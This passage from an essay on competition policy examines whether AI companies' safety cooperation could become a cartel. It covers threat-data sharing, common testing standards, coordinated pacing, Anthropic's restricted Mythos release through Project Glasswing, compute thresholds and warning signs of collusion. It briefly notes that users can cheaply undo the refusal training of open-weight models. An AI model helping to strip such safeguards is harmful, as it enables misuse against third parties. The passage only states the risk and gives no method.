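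Cheating would be even more profitable if the secret model helped build its successor, because the cheater's lead could then grow. Companies that sincerely wanted to slow down would need inspectors who knew about each company's training runs, and a cartel would want the same information.

### Three kinds of agreement

The risks also depend on what the companies agree about. As with airline alliances, cooperation is less likely to hurt customers when the companies contribute complements than when they sell substitutes.

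| | Sharing data on threats | Common testing standards | Coordinated pacing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What rivals learn | Suspicious accounts and patterns of use | Test methods, and perhaps scores and release dates | Training plans, computing use and progress |
| What output it restricts | None directly, though members may block the same customers | Models that fail the tests | New models, possibly including safe ones |
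| Whom it excludes | Developers outside the group | Developers that can't afford the tests or whose designs can't pass | Possibly developers that refuse to slow down |
| Complements or substitutes | Mostly complements | Some of each | Mostly substitutes |

An attacker blocked by one company can move to another, so each company's warnings help the others defend themselves. Companies could share account details, network addresses, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a code computed from a prompt, and it lets two companies check whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other.

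Warnings that AI companies share about attacks have to be recent and identify the attacker, so the advice once given to hospitals, to share only old, combined figures, doesn't suit them. Companies have to limit the subject instead, exchanging evidence of attacks and nothing about ordinary customers. Each company should also decide for itself whom to block. Otherwise a start-up that one company bans by mistake, or because it is a competitor, could lose access to every leading model.

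SpaceXAI does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and neither does any start-up. Smaller developers could benefit from the Forum's warnings, and an attacker who gets into a smaller developer's model can do harm that the Forum's members can't prevent.

Common tests can help customers compare products and spare each company from inventing its own. They resemble the standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks as long as any company may exceed the minimum they set. An agreement not to exceed that minimum would resemble the carmakers' agreement to keep the tanks small. Comparable scores would also make an agreement on quality easier to enforce. An independent laboratory could reduce this danger by testing unreleased models and keeping their scores and release dates from competitors until each model is public.

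Coordinated pacing most resembles the airlines' agreement to fly less, because it restricts the product itself. It can also save companies money. If a pact let Anthropic postpone a tenth of a $3.1 billion monthly computing bill, the company would spend $310 million less a month even if the delay made nobody safer. The companies also share an interest in preventing accidents, because a disaster at one could bring public anger and strict laws down on all of them, as nuclear operators feared after Three Mile Island. This shared interest makes a sincere pact plausible, but it doesn't show how long a delay the danger justifies.

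A pact would also tempt its members to act against developers that refused to join. SpaceX rents computing to several competitors, so it could exclude nonmembers by promising to supply only members.

### Project Glasswing

Companies can restrict access to a model without delaying it for everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview generally, because the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. It instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). The partners were to share information and best practices where they could.

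Madhavi Singh argued in a 2026 ProMarket article that Anthropic's decision to give only selected partners access to Mythos could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. Google could use Mythos to secure its browser while competing browser makers waited, and the security firm CrowdStrike had access that smaller competitors lacked. Singh also found it unclear how Anthropic chose the partners, and worried that their practices could become standards that outsiders had to meet. Singh suggested asking the Justice Department for a business review letter that limited what the partners shared and how long their exclusive access lasted. The department quickly issued several such letters during the Covid-19 pandemic.

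Anthropic's decision to withhold its own model didn't require an agreement, so section 1 doesn't forbid it. The information exchange and any joint decision about whom to exclude would be easier to challenge. The project also benefited people outside it. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and the maintainers' fix makes all its users safer.

Access has widened since April, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep competitors out. In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and in October it let security professionals apply for three levels of access. But Anthropic still decides who qualifies, and a rejected company can't appeal to anyone independent.

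Limiting release may also work only if several companies do it. Just Security points out that if comparable models exist, Chinese developers need access to only one of them to copy its abilities. Anthropic expected in June that many competitors would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If all these companies agreed to release such models only to chosen partners, they would be jointly restricting output, even though each could lawfully make the same decision alone.

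### Whether compute thresholds spare small companies

Many proposed AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumed that a model posed systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Supporters say such a compute threshold leaves small companies alone.

In the earlier example, a $20 million testing bill ruined a company with $100 million in sales, but a company that rents $150 million of computing a month could pay for the same tests with about four days' rent. The record also doesn't suggest that established companies wanted a low threshold in order to burden others. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described industry attempts to raise the EU's threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Challengers lobby for exemptions too. Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded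 Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it.

However, a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Suppose training a model just above the threshold costs $200 million, and testing it adds $20 million, or 10 percent. If the cost of computing halves every two years, the same training will cost $50 million after four years, and $20 million of tests will add 40 percent. A company just below the threshold may also keep its next model small to avoid the tests. Regulators could raise the threshold over time, but as methods improve, the same amount of computation may produce a more dangerous model. Distillation can already give a smaller model some of a stronger model's abilities.

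Other parts of the rules can burden companies below the threshold. Many small developers build products on open-weight models trained by others, so limiting the release of those models would raise their costs even if the law explicitly exempted small developers. A test that requires developers to monitor every user can have the same effect, because a company can monitor use of a model on its own servers but not of one that people have downloaded.

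Open-weight models pose a real danger because users can cheaply undo the training that makes them refuse harmful requests. As with plastic conduit, the question is whether a narrower rule would give the same protection. For example, a rule could restrict the release of only those open-weight models that give substantial help with biological weapons. An incumbent that prefers to restrict all open-weight models should have to explain what further harm the broader rule would prevent.

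### Warning signs

An agency that supervised a safety agreement could watch for signs that it had become a cartel, though each has possible innocent explanations.

| What to watch | Possible sign of a cartel | Possible innocent reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prices | Members stop cutting prices at the same time, although computing is getting cheaper | New models use more computing |
| Entry | Fewer new developers come close to the leaders, or suppliers refuse to rent to them | Training costs have risen for everyone |
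| Hiring | Researchers get fewer offers from other members, and smaller raises | Companies need fewer people during a pause |
| Membership | The group rejects companies that meet its published conditions | An applicant has poor security |
| Scope | The restriction covers more models or lasts longer, for changing reasons | Tests have found new dangers |

Delayed releases are weak evidence of a cartel by themselves, because a sincere safety agreement would cause them too. Duso and colleagues treated a loss of market share as a sign of collusion in research ventures, but companies that delayed releases for safety would also lose customers to companies outside the agreement. Coordination on prices or hiring is stronger evidence, because a promise to test models longer gives companies no reason to agree on what they charge or whom they recruit.

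The agency would need to judge prices by tracking the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks, because the price per token doesn't reflect how many tokens a model uses. It could also compare members' prices with those of developers outside the agreement. If only members stopped lowering their prices, a general rise in computing costs would be an unlikely explanation.

Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so investors' reactions offer another clue, as they did when news of deregulation lowered the value of trucking firms. A rise in members' shares after an announcement could mean that investors expect either less competition or fewer disasters. If the shares of excluded companies fell on the same day, that would favour the first explanation.

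The agency would have to start collecting this information before an agreement began. Otherwise, like the Civil Aeronautics Board, it would have nothing to compare the agreement with.
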